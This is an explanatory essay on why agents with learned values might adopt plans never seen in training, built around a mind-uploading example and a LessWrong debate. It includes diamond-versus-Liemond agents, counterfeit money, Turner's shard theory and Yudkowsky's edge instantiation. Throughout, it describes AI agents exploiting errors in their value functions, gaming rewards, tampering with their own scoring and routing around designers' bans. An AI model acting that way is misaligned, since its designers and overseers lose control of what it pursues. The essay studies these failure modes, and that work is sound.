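# Why an agent might serve its values by means it never met in training: the mind-uploading example

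## The uploading example and what it asks

Mind uploading is the idea of preserving a person's mind by running an emulation of their brain on a computer. Nobody has done this to a human, but some people pay companies to freeze their heads after death, hoping that a later generation will scan and emulate their brains.

Suppose that someone cares a great deal about saving lives, and learned to care from ordinary cases, such as a passer-by pulling a child out of a river or a neighbour surviving a heart attack. Every life in those cases was biological. This person then reasons that people living together in a pleasant simulation would count as alive, so helping people freeze their heads now, for uploading later, would save many lives. The plan appears to serve the person's value, even though the experiences that formed it involved neither freezers nor emulations.

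The example raises three questions about any agent, human or artificial, whose values form in one set of situations and then guide it in others. Why would a capable planner arrive at such a plan? Would an agent that reflects on its own thinking rule the plan out? Does someone who adopts it betray the value of saving lives, or extend it?

The example comes from *Do the Safety Properties of Powerful AI Systems Need to be Adversarially Robust? Why?*, a discussion on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence, and its sister site, the AI Alignment Forum. The discussion apparently dates from early 2023, since the opening post mentions ChatGPT's 100 million users. A safety property is adversarially robust if it holds even for inputs that a person or process has selected to break it. The opening author could see why a public chatbot needs such robustness, since some users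 try to break it on purpose, but found the need less obvious for powerful AI systems in general. The author suggested that if a system is trying to break its own safety properties, its designers have already made a serious mistake somewhere else.

One commenter answered that the pressure comes from inside the agent. The part of it that makes plans will look for whatever its learned values score highest, including things they score highly by mistake. The person who replied disagreed, saying that an agent that chooses how to plan has no reason to plan that way, and asked why an agent that had learned to want diamonds would ever think about making fake ones. The commenter responded with the example of a human being who could reflect and decide what to think about, but to whom the question "could I upload people?" still occurred. The commenter called the plan a "weird hack", especially from the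 standpoint of evolution, since an uploaded person has no genes.

The commenter offered the story as an intuition pump, meant to make a general claim feel plausible. It is not evidence of how any particular machine behaves. It has an advantage over most examples in AI safety because the agent is a person, so readers can imagine facing the choice themselves. They will disagree about whether the plan is sensible or horribly confused.

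### The parts of the agent

The exchange uses terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns from rewards, and they apply well enough to the life-saver. A *world model* is the part of an agent that predicts what will follow from its actions. The life-saver's world model consists of beliefs about what freezing does to brain tissue, how long a company can keep a freezer running, and whether anyone will ever build the scanner. A *value function* is the learned part that scores states or plans by how good they are likely to be. In a person, it roughly corresponds to the approval or dismay felt when picturing an outcome. The *planner* is whatever process generates and compares courses of action.

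In one round of planning, the planner proposes "help people to freeze their heads". The world model forecasts how many heads would be stored, how likely the technology is to arrive, and how many people would run in a simulation if it did. The value function scores this forecast, and the planner compares the score with that of another option, such as giving the same money to a lifeboat service. Some programs use a separate neural network for each of these jobs. In humans and other programs, "planner", "world model" and "value function" name jobs that a single tangle of machinery does all at once, and one can fairly worry that talking about "the planner" implies a little person inside the person.

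A *reflective agent* also decides what to think about and how to plan, and it judges those decisions by its values. Most adults do this without noticing. Someone who stops composing an angry letter because nothing good will come of it has judged a line of thought and dropped it. The life-saver could in principle drop the uploading idea in the same way, as soon as it starts to form.

Philosophers separate *final* values, which are what an agent wants for its own sake, from *instrumental* values, which are what it wants as a means to something else. In the example, freezing is instrumental, and any worth it has comes from the lives it would save. But the rescues the person learned from are consistent with more than one final value. A lifeguard may want people to live, or may have come to love the act of rescue itself. Both kinds of lifeguard would behave the same way at the beach, but only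 the one who wants people to live would have any reason to be interested in the freezing plan.

That is a small case of *distribution shift*, a difference between the situations in which an agent learned and those it later meets. The term usually suggests that the world has changed around the agent, as when a self-driving car that learned in sunshine has to drive in snow. In the uploading example, though, the life-saver itself thinks of uploading, and carrying out the plan would create the unfamiliar situation.

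### New routes, new instances and self-deception

Here, a plan is surprising if plans of its kind played no part in the situations that formed the agent's values. A plan can be surprising in different ways, and much confusion comes from not distinguishing them.

Someone who learned about saving lives from cases of drowning and heart attacks would find a new vaccine a surprising plan. The vaccine works in an unfamiliar way, but the people it saves go on living as usual, so it is a *new route* to a familiar outcome. To approve of it, the agent needs only correct beliefs about immunity, not a new judgement about what is good. Hardly anyone would say that the inventor of a vaccine had misunderstood what saving a life means.

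A *new instance* is an unfamiliar outcome that still counts as a success under the value, such as an uploaded person whom the life-saver counts as alive. Either the route or the outcome can be new without the other. Suppose uploading is common, and a neighbour saves an uploaded person by carrying the computer they run on out of a burning building. Carrying someone out of a fire is a familiar way to save a life, but the kind of person being saved is new. Or suppose doctors learn to thaw frozen patients and heal their bodies. The route would be very strange, but the outcome, a person walking out of a hospital, would be familiar.

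The uploading plan reaches a new instance by a new route, so critics can object to it in two separate ways. They can doubt that freezing and scanning will ever produce a working emulation, which disputes the life-saver's world model. Or they can accept every technical step but deny that the emulation would be the person the plan was meant to save, which disputes the value function. Whether an upload is the same person as the one who died is an old kind of philosophical problem, and progress in freezing will not settle it.

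*Self-deception* is a different case, in which a plan makes the agent believe its value is served when the agent predicts, while planning, that it won't be. Suppose the life-saver could take a pill that produced a lasting, vivid conviction of having saved a thousand people. At the moment of planning, the world model predicts one deluded person and no lives saved, and the value function scores that outcome at zero. After taking the pill, the agent would look back with great satisfaction, but this doesn't count in the plan's favor because the planner compares the scores it gives predicted outcomes now. An agent would take the pill only if it wanted the satisfaction, or if it planned by predicting its own future verdicts instead of judging the predicted facts.

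Neither the commenter nor the person who replied in the LessWrong discussion expected an agent that wants a million dollars to tamper with its own mind until it believes it has the money. The commenter then added a case that looks similar but involves no self-deception. Because of some inaccuracy in training, an agent might rate counterfeit money as highly as real money. When it prints a million in counterfeit notes, it correctly forecasts that the notes will be counterfeit, and its value function scores them highly. The agent is content with the result, and only the people who trained it, who wanted real dollars, have reason to object.

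To the agent, then, the counterfeit notes are a new instance of what it values, but to its trainers they are an *adversarial input*, AI researchers' term for a case that scores highly because of an error in the scoring. Both descriptions fit the same notes and the same agent, so calling the scoring wrong means little without saying from whose standpoint. The same is true of uploading. A life-saver who counts uploads as alive is not fooling anyone, even if evolution may have selected for something else or a sceptical neighbour might disagree.

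A borderline case is someone who half suspects that an upload is only a good likeness, sees that this would spoil a magnificent plan, and talks themselves out of the suspicion. This is not strictly self-deception as defined above, because the person has not predicted failure and then hidden the prediction. But it is close enough that a reflective agent would want to watch for it.

### A calculation

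Numbers make it easier to see what training did and did not settle. Suppose the life-saver has a fixed budget that can either pay for a conventional rescue, which will save 10 lives for certain, or preserve 1,000 people who would otherwise be lost, with a 5% chance that anyone ever uploads them. Let *w* be the worth of one upload as a fraction of one ordinary life saved, so *w* = 1 if an upload is just as good and *w* = 0 if it is worth nothing.

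The rescue scores 10. The freezing plan yields 0.05 × 1,000 = 50 uploads on average, so it scores 50*w*. It scores higher than the rescue when *w* is greater than 0.2.

This threshold is lower than one might expect. The life-saver can think an upload is worth only a quarter as much as a living person and still favour the freezers by 12.5 to 10. The life-saver also doesn't need to be sure that uploads are alive. Someone who gives a 30% chance to the view that uploads are fully alive, and otherwise thinks them worthless, will act as if *w* were 0.3. This assumes that one should average over moral doubts in the same way as over factual ones, which is contestable.

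The threshold moves with the odds of success:

| Chance that uploading happens | *w* at which the two options tie |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.02 |
| 5% | 0.2 |
| 1% | 1 |
| 0.5% | 2 |

At 1%, the plan can at best match the alternative unless an upload is worth more than an ordinary life saved, perhaps because it would last longer. At 50%, almost any concern for uploads is enough to favor the plan.

The arithmetic assumes that lives add up and that the agent is indifferent to risk. The second assumption matters because the technology will presumably arrive for everyone or for no one, leaving a 95% chance of saving nobody. If each frozen person had a separate 5% chance instead, the number of uploads would almost certainly be near 50. A cautious person could turn down the all-or-nothing gamble even with *w* at 1, without denying that uploads are alive.

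The life-saver's past experience fits every value of *w* equally well. An outcome's score is the number of biological lives saved plus *w* times the number of uploads. Training contained no uploads, so the term with *w* in it was always zero. For example, a fire from which three people escaped scores 3 + (*w* × 0), which is 3 whether *w* is 0, 0.2 or 1. More rescues of this kind would not narrow down the value of *w*.

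The agent will still act as though *w* had some value, and that value must come from something other than the count of past rescues. It plausibly comes from the features the agent learned to associate with a life worth saving. In ordinary rescues, a breathing body and a mind with memories, friends and plans always occurred together, so the agent could have learned to respond to either. *w* is near 0 if the agent responds to the breathing body, but may be near 1 if it responds to the mind. The life-saver in the example evidently responds to the mind, since the reasons given for counting uploads as alive are that the simulation is pleasant and that people in it can do things together.

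The claim that training did not constrain *w* at all is a little too strong for humans. People learn about life and death from more than rescues. They also hear ghost stories and spend time with relatives whose minds fail before their bodies do. These experiences affect what they will say about an upload, even though none of them involves one. The calculation isolates the effect of the rescues, which provided no information about uploads.

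### What adopting the plan requires

The freezing plan's score was 1,000 people times the chance of success times *w*, so it would be zero if any of those factors were zero. Someone also has to think of the plan before it can be scored. The life-saver therefore adopts the plan only if it comes to mind, the life-saver believes it is feasible, and its outcome counts as a success.

Each condition can fail without the others. A ship's surgeon in 1750 may have been as devoted to saving lives as anyone since, and might have counted an upload as alive if somebody had explained it, but he never thought of the plan. A neuroscientist today may have thought about the plan carefully and concluded that freezing destroys whatever makes a brain worth emulating. And someone who believes the procedure will work may regard the result as only a likeness of a person who has died.

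These people are hard to tell apart by their choice, since they all spend the money on lifeboats. If the neuroscientist has a *w* of 1 but puts the odds of success at only 0.5%, the freezing plan scores 5. It also scores 5 for the person who sees an upload as little more than a portrait, if that person has a *w* of 0.1 and puts the odds at 5%. In both cases the plan loses to the 10 certain lives. Yet a successful experiment on an animal brain might change the neuroscientist's decision and leave the other person's unchanged. An observer who has only seen an agent decline a surprising plan therefore doesn't know what would make the agent accept it.

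Besides meeting all three conditions, the plan has to beat the alternatives. At 5% odds, the freezing plan loses to saving 60 lives for certain, even if uploads count in full. Each condition is also a point where reflection could change the agent's choice. The agent might decide not to pursue the thought, check whether hope has inflated its estimate of the odds, or ask whether it really stands by the *w* it is about to act on.

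Feasibility is mostly a question for engineers and biologists, and the philosophical disagreements are mainly about the other two conditions. Whether the agent thinks of the plan depends on whether a capable planner searches for whatever its value function would score highest, or for ways to get the things it already pictures when it thinks of saving lives. Whether the outcome counts depends on *w*, a number that training left open. The dispute is over what may properly fix that number and whether anyone other than the agent is entitled to say that it came out wrong.

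## The view that a capable planner will find the surprising plan

The commenter who told the uploading story thinks that a capable planner searches for whatever its value function would score highest. If so, surprising plans need no special explanation, because an agent will come across them in the ordinary course of looking for good ones. The argument has four steps:

1. Training produces a value function that scores familiar cases correctly but scores some unfamiliar ones far too high, as judged by the trainers.
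2. The planner looks for plans with high scores.
3. Outside training, the agent has options it never had before, and nobody has checked how the value function scores them.
4. Some of these options get mistakenly high scores, so the planner tends to find them and the agent carries them out.

None of this requires malice. Another participant in the LessWrong discussion compared the situation to a tabletop role-playing game whose referee has planned a series of epic battles. The players notice that the referee's alchemy rules let them make an enormous explosion from bread, garlic and a basic healing potion, and they use it to kill every enemy, including the final boss. They have nothing against the referee and are trying hard to win within the rules.

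The value function will also score some good plans too low, but the planner passes over those, so the only errors it selects for are ones that raise a score.

The commenter described a program in which this happens literally. One of its three neural networks proposes promising actions, another predicts their results, and the third scores the predictions. The program uses Monte Carlo tree search to explore many branching sequences of actions, then takes the action whose predicted outcome scores best. If the scoring network overrates some outcome, the rest of the program in effect searches for that outcome. The commenter exempted programs that only predict what a person would do or write, and in early 2023 put language models in that group because they had no planner searching for high scores.

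Training corrects the errors that the agent exploits while its trainers are watching, but the commenter described how the habit of exploiting them could survive. Suppose that the agent stumbles on an overrated outcome about every 100 training steps. The high score reinforces its habit of trying odd tricks. People label the outcome bad, and over the next 50 steps or so training lowers the score. The correction changes the value function but doesn't punish the habit, which just isn't reinforced again until the agent finds another error about 50 steps later. The figures are invented, and the commenter said only that the habit could persist, depending on the details.

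### Diamonds and Liemonds

The commenter's fullest example is an agent whose designers want it to make diamonds. They specified this goal imperfectly, so the agent values real diamonds and much cheaper fakes, called "Liemonds", alike. It is deciding what to think about next and has three options: simulating other superintelligences (AIs far more capable than humans), some of which might be hostile; researching how to make diamonds; or researching how to make Liemonds.

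The agent is reflective and suspects that a hostile superintelligence could deceive it, even from inside a simulation, so it rejects the first option. It then notices that it could make vastly more Liemonds than diamonds, so it chooses the Liemond research. The people watching would have preferred the diamond research, and they are even less happy when the agent fills the universe with Liemonds, though the agent itself is perfectly satisfied.

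This story was a response to the claim that a reflective agent avoids such traps automatically. The commenter accepted that reflection protects the agent from the hostile superintelligence. The agent can foresee being deceived about how many diamonds it is making, so it has the same reason to refuse the simulation that the life-saver has to refuse the pill.

But making Liemonds, like printing the counterfeit notes, involves no false belief. When the agent reflects on its decision, it finds that it reasoned well by its own values. It has no standard by which Liemonds count for less, so it has no grounds to object.

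As with uploads, the fakes don't need to score as highly as the real thing. If the same budget buys 100 diamonds or 10,000 Liemonds, the agent will prefer the Liemonds as long as each scores more than a hundredth as much as a diamond. The cheaper the fake, the smaller the error in the value function needed to make the agent prefer it.

The commenter first described Liemonds as fakes made to pass for real diamonds, which suggests that the agent mistakes them for diamonds. But an agent that sets out to make Liemonds must know that they differ from diamonds, since it has to use a different process. The example therefore works best if the agent knows the difference and doesn't care, just as the life-saver knows that an upload has no biological body. An agent that cared about the difference but couldn't always detect it would have a reason to get better instruments.

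### Why the view expects invention

The commenter argued that an agent could think of Liemonds without having met any in training, because inventors often think of things they have never met. Nikola Tesla had never seen an alternating-current motor like the one he invented, but he knew enough about electricity and magnetism to reason about one. Likewise, an agent needs a world model it can use to predict what a new plan would do, but it doesn't need to remember the plan succeeding.

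The same goes for the agent that rates counterfeit money as highly as real money. The commenter argued that if it can think of earning money by starting a restaurant, working as a programmer or opening a printing shop, it can also think of counterfeiting. The plan is probably quite similar to the one for the printing shop. The value function only has to return a high number when the world model forecasts a large pile of notes, which doesn't require a concept of forgery. A smart agent also compares several plans, so it may still choose counterfeiting even if it thinks of an honest plan first.

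The agent can also find a surprising plan without searching its own value function for mistakes. In a type of program called an actor-critic, one network (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) scores them, and training adjusts the actor towards what the critic scores well. In the commenter's example, the critic overrates blue diamonds, and the actor picks up this bias during training. Later, the actor is in a room with a bucket of blue paint. A sufficiently intelligent actor might well paint the diamonds blue, even if it had never come across paint before.

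On this view, a more capable agent is more likely to find surprising plans. An agent that only repeated what had worked before would probably never think of Liemonds, but it wouldn't invent much else either. Tesla's example shows that a capable agent could think of Liemonds, but Tesla was trying to build a motor, and the agent might not be looking for anything like Liemonds.

### Blocking a line of thought

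Perhaps the agent could learn not to pursue certain thoughts. The commenter called these learned blocks "patches" and doubted that they would generalise any better than the value function. A patch that stops the agent making fakes but not diamonds has to tell the two apart in situations that training never covered, which the value function has already failed to do. If only one type of Liemond was possible during training, the agent may have learned to avoid that type. When another type becomes possible later, neither the patch nor the value function has been trained on it.

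The commenter compared finding a Liemond plan to finding one of 1,000 needles in a haystack. Patches might remove all but five of the needles, but the planner would still be searching, and it is good at searching. The designers could keep restricting the agent's thoughts until it was safe, but then it would be unable to do much. Otherwise they would have to hope that the planner happened to miss every plan that exploited an error in the value function, and the commenter saw no reason to expect that.

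Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on a site where the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky published much of his work, describes the same difficulty from the designers' side. In its example, programmers give an AI the goal of making humans happy. At first it tells jokes and takes out the garbage, but as it becomes more capable it thinks of giving people heroin. The programmers add a penalty for heroin, so it turns to cocaine. When they penalise every prohibited drug, it plans to invent a new one. After further bans it considers paying humans to administer heroin, then advertising to persuade people to take it voluntarily. Each new plan resembles the last because plans similar to a banned one score well for the same reasons.

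According to Arbital, this happens only when the AI is searching for something that many similar plans could provide, the setting is too complicated for anyone to list all those plans, and the designers lack an exact definition of what they want. A ban on taking the centre square in noughts and crosses would work, because a person can check the other eight squares and see that none is equivalent to the centre.

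At least one real program has behaved this way. A reader of *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, a post about whether an AI could learn a general rule from specific bans, pointed to Eurisko, a program by Douglas Lenat that devised strategies for a naval wargame. Several times, when the rules changed, it found a nearby strategy that was still legal. However, a wargame has a clear winner, so the case is weak evidence about agents with vaguer goals.

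The post considers a robot that breaks a white vase while cleaning. After a ban on breaking white vases, it breaks a blue one, and so on through several more colours. The obvious remedy is for the robot to learn from these bans that it shouldn't break vases at all. Another reader remarked that a child whose grandfather yells at him for breaking a white vase doesn't conclude that he may break other things. So blocks can generalise, and the commenter claimed only that they generalise no better than values do. Even so, two imperfect safeguards could catch more bad plans than one if they miss different plans. How much this helps depends on how thoroughly the planner searches for plans that both miss.

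### Earlier versions of the argument

The commenter's worry has a long history in AI safety. In *Edge instantiation*, Yudkowsky (2016) argued that the highest-scoring plan tends to be a weird extreme. His main example was Bill Hibbard's proposal to train AIs to recognise smiling humans and give them the goal of making people smile. Yudkowsky objected that such an AI would fill the universe with microscopic smiley faces, because the score rises with the number of smiles and smaller faces leave room for more of them. The extreme result comes from maximising that number, since an agent that picked at random from everything that counted as a smile might choose something fairly normal.

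He also described an agent that floods the workplace when told to fill a cauldron. If its designers forbid it to move more than 50 kilograms of material, it builds other agents to carry the water. If they give it full marks for four buckets and no extra credit for more, it may keep refilling the cauldron to raise its chance of success from 99.9% to 99.99%. An agent can also look safe until it gains new options. While the smile-maximiser is too weak to make microscopic faces, it has to make people smile in ordinary ways.

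Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, argued that a system whose objective depends on only some of the variables in a problem will often push the others to extreme values, and people may care about some of those others. He likened this to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth discusses a theorem by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell that makes a version of this view precise. Suppose every feature of the world takes resources to provide, resources are limited, and the agent's score counts only some features. Maximising the score then drives every uncounted feature to its lowest possible level. If one were still above that level, the agent could cut it, use the freed resources on a feature the score does count, and score higher.

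In one of Neth's examples, the true value of a state is its happiness *x* plus its beauty *y*, neither of which can fall below zero. Limited resources keep 2^*x* + 2^*y* at or below 20. The best state has *x* and *y* both at about 3.32, for a total of 6.64. An agent that counts only happiness ends up with *x* at about 4.25 and *y* at zero, for a total of 4.25. That is worse than a starting state with 3 of each, which totals 6, but slightly better than one with 2 of each, which totals 4 and has less beauty to lose. Neth therefore doesn't think the theorem alone shows that maximising an incomplete score does harm.

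Others doubt that extreme values are as likely as Russell suggests. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* points out that his claim is less obvious when an objective only requires variables to take plausible values. This objection might apply to an agent that wants ten diamonds, but it applies less to one that wants as many as possible. *AGI is likely to be cautious* argues that an agent is likely to choose extreme values only if it knows its environment perfectly.

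The LessWrong discussion began with a passage from *Why Agent Foundations?* (Wentworth, 2022), which tells the story of a Soviet factory that made tiny, useless nails when planners rewarded it for the number it produced. When the planners rewarded weight instead, it made nails like lumps of steel. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a stand-in for something valuable stops being a good stand-in once people optimise for it.

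But Wentworth thinks that some definitions can withstand any amount of pressure. To stop a device from leaking secrets by radio, engineers might ensure that the leaked signal has zero correlation with the signals inside. An eavesdropper may still recover something using more complex statistics. But if the signals have zero mutual information, meaning that neither reveals anything about the other, even the cleverest eavesdropper will recover nothing. Wentworth wants equally robust definitions for values and goals.

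No one has such a definition for saving lives. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that training always leaves some gap between the objective developers intend and the one a system pursues. Without a mathematical description of the gap, nobody can tell a harmless one from one that will cause disaster under strong optimisation. This is a reason to be cautious about small errors, but it doesn't show that any particular error is dangerous.

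### What planning aims at

Yudkowsky's smile-maximiser and the nail factory both pursue a score, but it is less clear that an agent with learned values does. In the comments on Arbital's article, a reader named Paul agreed that an AI pursuing an explicit, directly defined goal would have these problems. He took this as a reason to expect reasonable people to build something else.

The commenter in the LessWrong discussion agreed that agents don't necessarily pursue the rewards they got in training. The diamond agent's trainers rewarded it for real diamonds, so an agent pursuing those rewards would make real diamonds. But the commenter expected a capable planner to pursue high scores from the agent's own value function, even if its designers hadn't called any component by that name. The person who replied agreed that this described the tree-search program, but thought that in most agents,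 values would direct the search towards diamonds themselves. Such an agent might accept a Liemond if someone handed it one, but have no reason to look for a way to make them. So the case for surprising plans depends mainly on its second step, that the planner is looking for high scores.

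## The view that an agent's values keep it from looking for such plans

The person who replied to the uploading story sees a high score from the value function as only a side effect of finding diamonds, though the score may help the agent choose between plans it has already thought of. This view draws on shard theory, which AI safety researchers Alex Turner and Quintin Pope developed together to explain how people and AI systems acquire values.

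### Values as influences on decisions

Turner uses "value", or *shard*, for anything in an agent that pushes its decisions in a particular direction in certain situations. His main example, in *Alignment allows "nonrobust" decision-influences and doesn't require robust grading* (2022), is a person who values candy. He pictures this value as a bundle of a few thousand small rules, built up by tens of thousands of rewarding experiences over a lifetime. One rule makes the person grab candy when they see it. Another makes getting candy a goal for the planner when they are hungry, low on sugar and have a rough idea of how to get some. A third makes their mouth water if they hear the word "candy" when they are a little hungry.

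Someone who lost the third rule would still value candy, as would someone whose rules were all slightly weaker or whose mouth watered at the word "sweets" instead. Replacing the concept of candy with that of a flower would matter much more, since the person would then eat flowers when hungry. But many different bundles of rules amount to valuing candy, so Turner sees little sense in asking whether a shard is perfect. Similarly, two students can both value doing well at school even if one cares a bit more about grades and the other about learning.

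A value also doesn't have to work well in every situation. Turner describes a man who is kind except when he stays at a particular holiday home with his wife, where he becomes abusive. If he knows this about himself and isn't already there, he will avoid the house. Charles Foster, whom Turner cites, pointed out the drawback that an influence an AI learns in one situation may also fail to appear in another where its designers want it.

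On this account, the candy shard directs the candy lover's planner towards candy, not towards making the shard itself fire. A search for whatever makes the shard fire hardest would probably find some bizarre stimulus and not a future full of candy. The person's brain contains no number for candy-value that they are trying to maximise. Turner sums this up by saying that values steer optimisation and are not its target.

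Turner makes the same point about training with the phrase "reward is not the optimization target". Rewards strengthen the habits of thought that led to them, but the trained agent needn't want rewards. A participant in the LessWrong discussion gave the example of GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI trained to predict text with as few errors as possible. If someone asks GPT-3 to choose its own training material, it doesn't pick the most predictable text. Human brains also learn by predicting what they will see, yet people don't spend all day in dark rooms, where that is easy to predict. The person who replied to the uploading story thought the same was true of the value function.

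### The two children

Turner imagines a mother whose son has been goofing off at school, and supposes she could change what he cares about. She could turn him into evaluation-child, who cares about doing whatever she would rate as working hard and behaving well, or into value-child, who cares about working hard and behaving well themselves.

At first, both boys would do their homework. But the mother finds the gym teacher attractive and unknowingly gives higher ratings to plans that involve him. Once evaluation-child works this out, he can improve his rating by hanging around the gym. The cleverer he gets, the more of his mother's mistakes he will find and be able to exploit. To keep him working, she would need to correctly rate every plan he could think of.

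Value-child could learn the same fact about his mother and have no use for it, because time in the gym isn't time spent working, however highly she rates it.

Value-child's own judgement is fallible too. He might feel that he is working very hard when he colour-codes his notes, and waste an afternoon on it. But if he discovered this bias, he would colour-code less, because he wants to get work done. Evaluation-child responds to discovering an error by exploiting it. Value-child would exploit errors in his own judgement only if he also wanted to feel that he was working hard. In the diamond case, the person who replied called the equivalent desire a "diamond-shard-shard", meaning a shard that aims to satisfy the diamond shard instead of to get diamonds.

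The story shows that the two motives differ, but it doesn't explain how a parent could produce one and not the other. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who debated the essay with Turner, asked why training wouldn't produce a value close to the intended one but not the same. He imagined an "almost-value-child" who values doing challenging things that require hard work, and so enrols in harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse grades.

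### Deciding what to think about

When an agent picks the best-looking of several plans, it tends to favour plans that it has overrated. Statisticians and AI researchers call this the optimiser's curse, and it gets worse as the number of plans grows. Turner doesn't claim that anyone can escape it completely. If he considers three research projects and is grumpy while thinking about the best one, he may choose another. But he expects such errors to stay fairly small unless an agent searches an enormous range of plans indiscriminately or sets out to fool its own judgement. He argues that a reflective agent would avoid both.

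His argument concerns an AI that wants diamonds and is deciding what to think about next:

1. The agent considers two lines of thought. It could work on better ways to make diamonds, or it could explore plans that involve simulating hostile superintelligences.
2. Its world model predicts where each would lead. A simulated superintelligence might trick the agent into believing that the simulation was an excellent way to make diamonds.
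3. The agent judges these predictions by its present values. It wants diamonds, and being tricked would produce few of them.
4. It therefore drops the simulation and works on making diamonds.

This agent doesn't need a flawless test for diamonds, because it has its own reasons to avoid situations in which its test would fail. It can avoid only the ones it foresees, though. Turner accepts that something could still fool a diamond shard and that an agent could mispredict where a thought would lead, but he claims that no part of the agent is trying to cause such mistakes.

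Pope made a similar point about people in the LessWrong discussion. Human values aren't robust against every possible input, but people get by because they don't seek out the inputs that would mislead them most. Suppose a genie offers someone a 30,000-word book, perfectly optimised to convince them that it contains the solution to AI alignment, the problem of giving AI systems the goals their designers intend. The reader would presumably finish the book convinced. But they can see before opening it that the genie chose its contents to persuade them, so being convinced would be weak evidence that the solution works.

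Turner outlined how a program might plan this way in preliminary pseudocode, which isn't meant to run, and warned that it left a lot out. The agent starts with a plan to do nothing. Its world model predicts the outcome, and the diamond shard scores it. The world model then generates five changes to the plan. The agent considers them in order, adopts the first one that raises the score, and has the world model generate more. When it finds no more improvements, it carries out the plan, which may itself be to think in some other way, such as by researching diamond synthesis.

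Suppose doing nothing yields no diamonds, and the third suggestion is to search a drawer that probably holds two. The agent adopts this suggestion because it improves on the current plan, without considering the fourth, even if that would have yielded a hundred. The published code mistakenly predicts the consequences of the old plan instead of the changed one, so as written it would never find an improvement. This is easy to fix and doesn't affect the idea.

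Shah raised a more serious complaint, that the program keeps changing its plan to raise the score the diamond shard gives, which looks very much like optimising the score. Turner replied that using a score is different from wanting a high one. Suppose the world model generates a plan to tamper with the scoring process so that it returns huge numbers. An agent that wanted high scores would favour this plan, but the agent in the pseudocode would predict that tampering produces no diamonds, so its diamond shard would give the plan a low score.

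Turner added that the two agents would also think of different plans, because training had rewarded them for different things, just as an animal-welfare activist and a businessman think of different options rather than merely ranking the same ones differently. Shah accepted much of this but didn't see how it changed the overall picture, and Turner admitted that he lacked a good general definition of the kind of agent he had in mind. Turner's reply answers the tampering case well, since there the agent itself forecasts a high score without the diamonds to match, but it doesn't address an outcome that the diamond shard scores highly when the forecast is accurate.

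### What training reinforces

Turner proposes building an agent that wants diamonds by taking a model that already knows a lot about the world and rewarding it for collecting them. If this goes well early on, the model forms a strong diamond shard and then has its own reasons to protect that shard.

The person who replied in the LessWrong discussion explained why an agent with this sort of history wouldn't look for fakes. During training, rewards followed thoughts that led to real diamonds, such as the idea of studying geology to find out where diamonds form. The rewards made these thoughts, and the concept of a diamond they relied on, more influential. No reward followed the thought of finding a loophole in that concept. Making fakes takes a different process from making diamonds, so the agent won't do it by accident, and nothing in its training inclines it to do so on purpose.

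On this view, the planner is a tool that works on whatever goal the agent gives it. People use theirs to find a route to a bar, get food or work out how to win a promotion. They could use it to find out how to get the highest possible score from their own value function, but they rarely have reason to. They also reject some of its plans for being too extreme or conflicting with other things they want.

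When such an agent enters a new environment, it has to find out how to get diamonds there. It might look up the word "diamond", or read about hard, clear stones and wedding rings. What it learns will mostly be about real diamonds. Each diamond it obtains strengthens the methods that led to it, which makes the next search more likely to end in a real diamond. The person who replied expected this cycle to keep the agent's concept of a diamond accurate.

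This was also the answer to the worry that a habit of trying odd tricks could survive training. Even if nothing punishes that habit, the habits that produce diamonds keep getting stronger, so the odd tricks influence the agent less and less. Whether they fade quickly enough depends on how often each kind of habit is rewarded, which neither side had measured.

The person who replied compared planning to choosing among computer-generated pictures of faces. Suppose a program that has learned to draw faces produces 10,000 pictures, and a flawed face detector picks the five it scores highest. The person bet that all five would still be faces, because the program hardly ever produces the meaningless patterns that would score even higher. Likewise, an agent that gets its ideas from experience of successful plans will rarely think of the bizarre plans its value function overrates. The commenter agreed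 about the pictures but noted that 10,000 isn't very many to choose from.

Pope thinks that human values also affect which plans come to mind. In a 2023 interview with Daniel Filan on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety, he gave the example of trying to get someone's mother out of a burning building. People think first of firefighters rescuing her. They don't think of the building exploding and throwing her body clear, although that would also get her out. They then pick the plan they prefer from those they have thought of.

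Filan objected that people also think of whatever is easy or familiar, which has little to do with their values. Pope agreed that there was no sharp line between such habits and values, but said that people count a tendency as one of their values if they endorse it on reflection and others encourage it. Values can also distort the imagination. According to Pope, if researchers penalise groups of beetles for breeding too fast, people tend to expect the beetles to nobly restrain themselves, which is bad evolutionary biology.

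### Does the protection last?

Turner's essay includes an imaginary conversation with Nate Soares, a critic of shard theory from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI. Turner's version of Soares suspects that the hard part of the problem has just moved somewhere less obvious. He says that as an AI improves itself, it will in effect consider more and more options, and this will bring the optimiser's curse back.

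Turner answers that an agent that cares about diamonds wouldn't want to become "smart" in a way that left it deluded, because it would then make fewer diamonds. The imaginary Soares points out that the AI now has to solve the alignment problem for its own successors. Turner accepts this but thinks the AI would have advantages that human designers lack. Turner wrote both parts, so the conversation shows how he understood the criticism, not how far Soares would accept his answers. He also assumes that the agent can predict the effects of changing its own mind, which may be hardest when the changes are large.

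A reader of the essay raised a different objection, that intelligent agents don't remain bundles of habits. If value-child moved to a tropical island to live with a grandmother who never disciplined him, and had to take his classes by video, few of his old habits would fit. But if he had realised that he values working hard, he could make that an explicit goal and watch for new distractions from the first day. The reader thought that a sufficiently advanced AI would do this with all its shards and combine the results into one overall goal. That goal might look very different from the original shards, as when a kind person becomes a utilitarian and does something terrible for the greater good.

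Another reader answered that value-child would adopt such a goal only if its existing shards favoured doing so, and that they would resist a goal that threatened them. Few kind children grow up to abandon their kindness for an ideology. This argument is reassuring about wholesale changes of character, but it is less relevant to the life-saver. After a lifetime of ordinary rescues, the life-saver can adopt the explicit goal of saving lives without giving anything up, and will then find that the goal covers cases the rescues didn't.

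Turner and Pope refined the view in these exchanges but kept it. Turner revised his wording and blamed some of the disagreement on unclear writing. He also agreed with a critic that a small change in the strength of an agent's shards could sometimes cause an abrupt change in its behaviour, and called this a key source of danger. In the 2023 interview, Pope still thought the best way to align an AI was to have it form values by a process as close as possible to the human one.

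### The view applied to uploading

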